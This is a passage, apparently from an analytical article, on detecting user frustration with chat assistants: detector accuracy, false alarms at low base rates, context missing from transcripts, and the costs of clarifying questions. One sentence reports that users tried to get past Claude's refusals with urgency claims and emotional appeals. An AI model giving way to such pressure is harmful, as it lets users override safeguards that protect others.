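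This gain only raised anomaly detection to the level that the small trained model had reached without the previous message. That model hardly improved when it received the previous message as well (33.2 per cent). In Polish and Japanese, the previous message made almost no difference. The Spanish result is based on six dissatisfied messages, and the score fell by 15 points when the researchers converted the text into numbers with a different method. The assistant's answer was more useful than the previous message in all three of these languages, but the samples are too small to show whether language or culture is the reason.

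Two of the conversations show how much dissatisfaction can differ from visible friction. An English-speaking user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received ten, and then asked for "5 more". The exchange shows no sign of a problem, yet the user had marked the ten ideas as dissatisfying. A Japanese user asked about a television drama, and the assistant said that no repeats were planned. The user replied, "No, that's the one currently airing". A model used to detect friction would very probably flag this misunderstanding, but the user hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying.

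A user labeled as dissatisfied may not be frustrated, since someone who wants a shorter text may be only slightly disappointed. The labels also show which answer disappointed a user, but not what was wrong with it.

The study also left out some of the people who may have been most annoyed. In 50 of 157 English conversations, the user stopped writing after a dissatisfying answer, so there was no next message to analyse. Some of these users may have given up in frustration, while others may have decided that the answer was good enough. A detector that relies on the user's next message can't detect frustration in any of these cases.

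### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that does much better than these can give mostly wrong alarms if frustration is rare. Take 100 messages, five of them from frustrated users, and a detector that catches 80 per cent of the frustrated messages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented. The detector flags four of the five frustrated messages and 9.5 of the other 95, so the share of alarms that are right is

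4 / (4 + 9.5) = about 30 per cent

Suppose the system also identifies the source of the frustration, and is right for 60 per cent of the users who are frustrated. Then 2.4 of the 13.5 alarms, or about 18 per cent, lead to the right diagnosis. The others either concern someone who isn't frustrated or come with the wrong diagnosis.

The result depends heavily on how common frustration is and how often the detector flags contented users:

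| Frustrated messages per 100 | Other messages wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right | Alarms with the right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 68% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 67% | 40% |

The same detector could therefore be fairly useful on a complaints line and a nuisance in a general assistant. Reducing its false alarm rate from 10 to 2 per cent would make it about as useful in the general assistant as if users there were four times as likely to be frustrated.

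Nobody can yet replace the invented 60 per cent with a measured figure. Shao and colleagues' data include sources of frustration for 124,224 conversations, but no accounts from the users to compare them with. Saito and colleagues have labels from the users themselves, but these don't include the source of the frustration.

### What the transcript leaves out

Sometimes the evidence for why a user is frustrated is not in the conversation at all. For example, three people might each ask an assistant for a spreadsheet formula, get one that doesn't work, and write "That's still wrong."

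One user has to present the figures in twenty minutes, so she needs a number she can use now, even if someone has to work it out by hand. On a quiet afternoon, she would have shrugged and tried again.

The second user spent the previous evening on the same formula with a different assistant and has already tried everything this one is about to suggest. Users rarely mention such a history, as the Firefox user did by saying "we've done this before". An assistant that stores a user's earlier chats could find some of these failed attempts, but not those made elsewhere.

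The third wants to know whether her shop can afford another employee. She thinks she can find out from the formula, but it leaves out taxes, so even a correct version wouldn't be enough. Her goal isn't in the transcript because she asked only about the formula.

A classifier must give the same answer for all three conversations because they are identical. It would probably attribute the frustration to the assistant's faulty formula, which would be partly right each time. But the source of a frustration includes the blocked goal, and each person has a different goal. Correcting the formula would solve the second person's problem, help the first only if it happened quickly, and not help the third.

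Users sometimes mention a deadline or explain why a task matters, but the explanation may not be reliable. Shao and colleagues found a group of conversations in which users tried to get past Claude's refusals by pressuring it, including with claims of urgency and appeals to emotion. The same message, "I need this in ten minutes," could describe a real deadline or be an attempt to get a different answer.

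### When to ask

An assistant could ask the three spreadsheet users what they need. Whether this is better than guessing depends on how good the guess is and how much trouble the question causes. Suppose that the right remedy saves a frustrated user ten minutes and a wrong one wastes five. If the assistant guesses the source correctly with probability *p*, the average benefit in minutes is

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

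If *p* is 60 per cent, guessing saves four minutes on average. If a question takes one minute to answer and leads to the right remedy 90 per cent of the time, asking saves 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5 minutes, so it is better unless the assistant guesses correctly more than 83 per cent of the time. But if answering takes five minutes because the user has to explain everything again, asking saves only 3.5 minutes, slightly less than guessing at 60 per cent.

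False alarms strengthen the case for asking. In the example with 100 messages, the detector raised 13.5 alarms and correctly diagnosed 2.4 of them. If the assistant applied a remedy after every alarm, it would save the correctly diagnosed users 24 minutes and waste about 55 minutes of everyone else's time, assuming that an unnecessary remedy also wastes five minutes. If it asked a question after every alarm, it would save the four frustrated users 30 minutes and take less than ten minutes of the contented users' time.

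If nearly all the cases that the model assigned to both sides began with a vague request, such requests played a part in about 61 per cent of the flagged conversations, and a clarifying question might have prevented some of that friction. In a WildChat example, a user asked for a comic video script in which "NK" answers common questions from the internet. The assistant wrote a script about North Korea, and the user had to explain what the letters meant. A short question at the start could have prevented this. But a question would seldom help in the 28.5 per cent of cases where Claude lacked the ability to do what the user wanted.

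Evidence that questions improve the outcome is weaker. Shao and colleagues found that friction was productive in 67.1 per cent of the conversations in which users tried to clear up a possible misunderstanding, for instance by asking a question, compared with 61.8 per cent for direct repairs. But these questions came from users, not from Claude. The model also labelled friction as productive if it led to clarification, so a conversation in which someone asked for clarification was likely to get this label whether or not the user got what she wanted. To test whether an assistant's questions help, an experiment would have to let it question some users and not others, then ask both groups whether they had achieved their goals.

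Such an experiment couldn't measure success by the friction rate, because repeated clarifications count as friction. An assistant that asked more questions might score worse even if its users were better off.

Asking "Are you frustrated?" would annoy many of the users wrongly flagged as frustrated, and it wouldn't reveal the source of the frustration. A question about the task, such as "Is the formula giving an error, or is the result not what you need?", is useful whatever the user's mood. But it would help the shop owner only if she realised that the formula left out taxes. A list of choices would need a space for other answers, since it may leave out the actual cause, such as a deadline or last night's failed attempt.

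A company could test how well a language model identifies the source of users' frustration by asking a random sample of users what went wrong and comparing their answers with the model's classifications of the same conversations. Users can be mistaken about why they are annoyed, so a disagreement would not always mean that the model was wrong. The sample would also miss many people who closed the chat after a bad answer, unless the company contacted them later.
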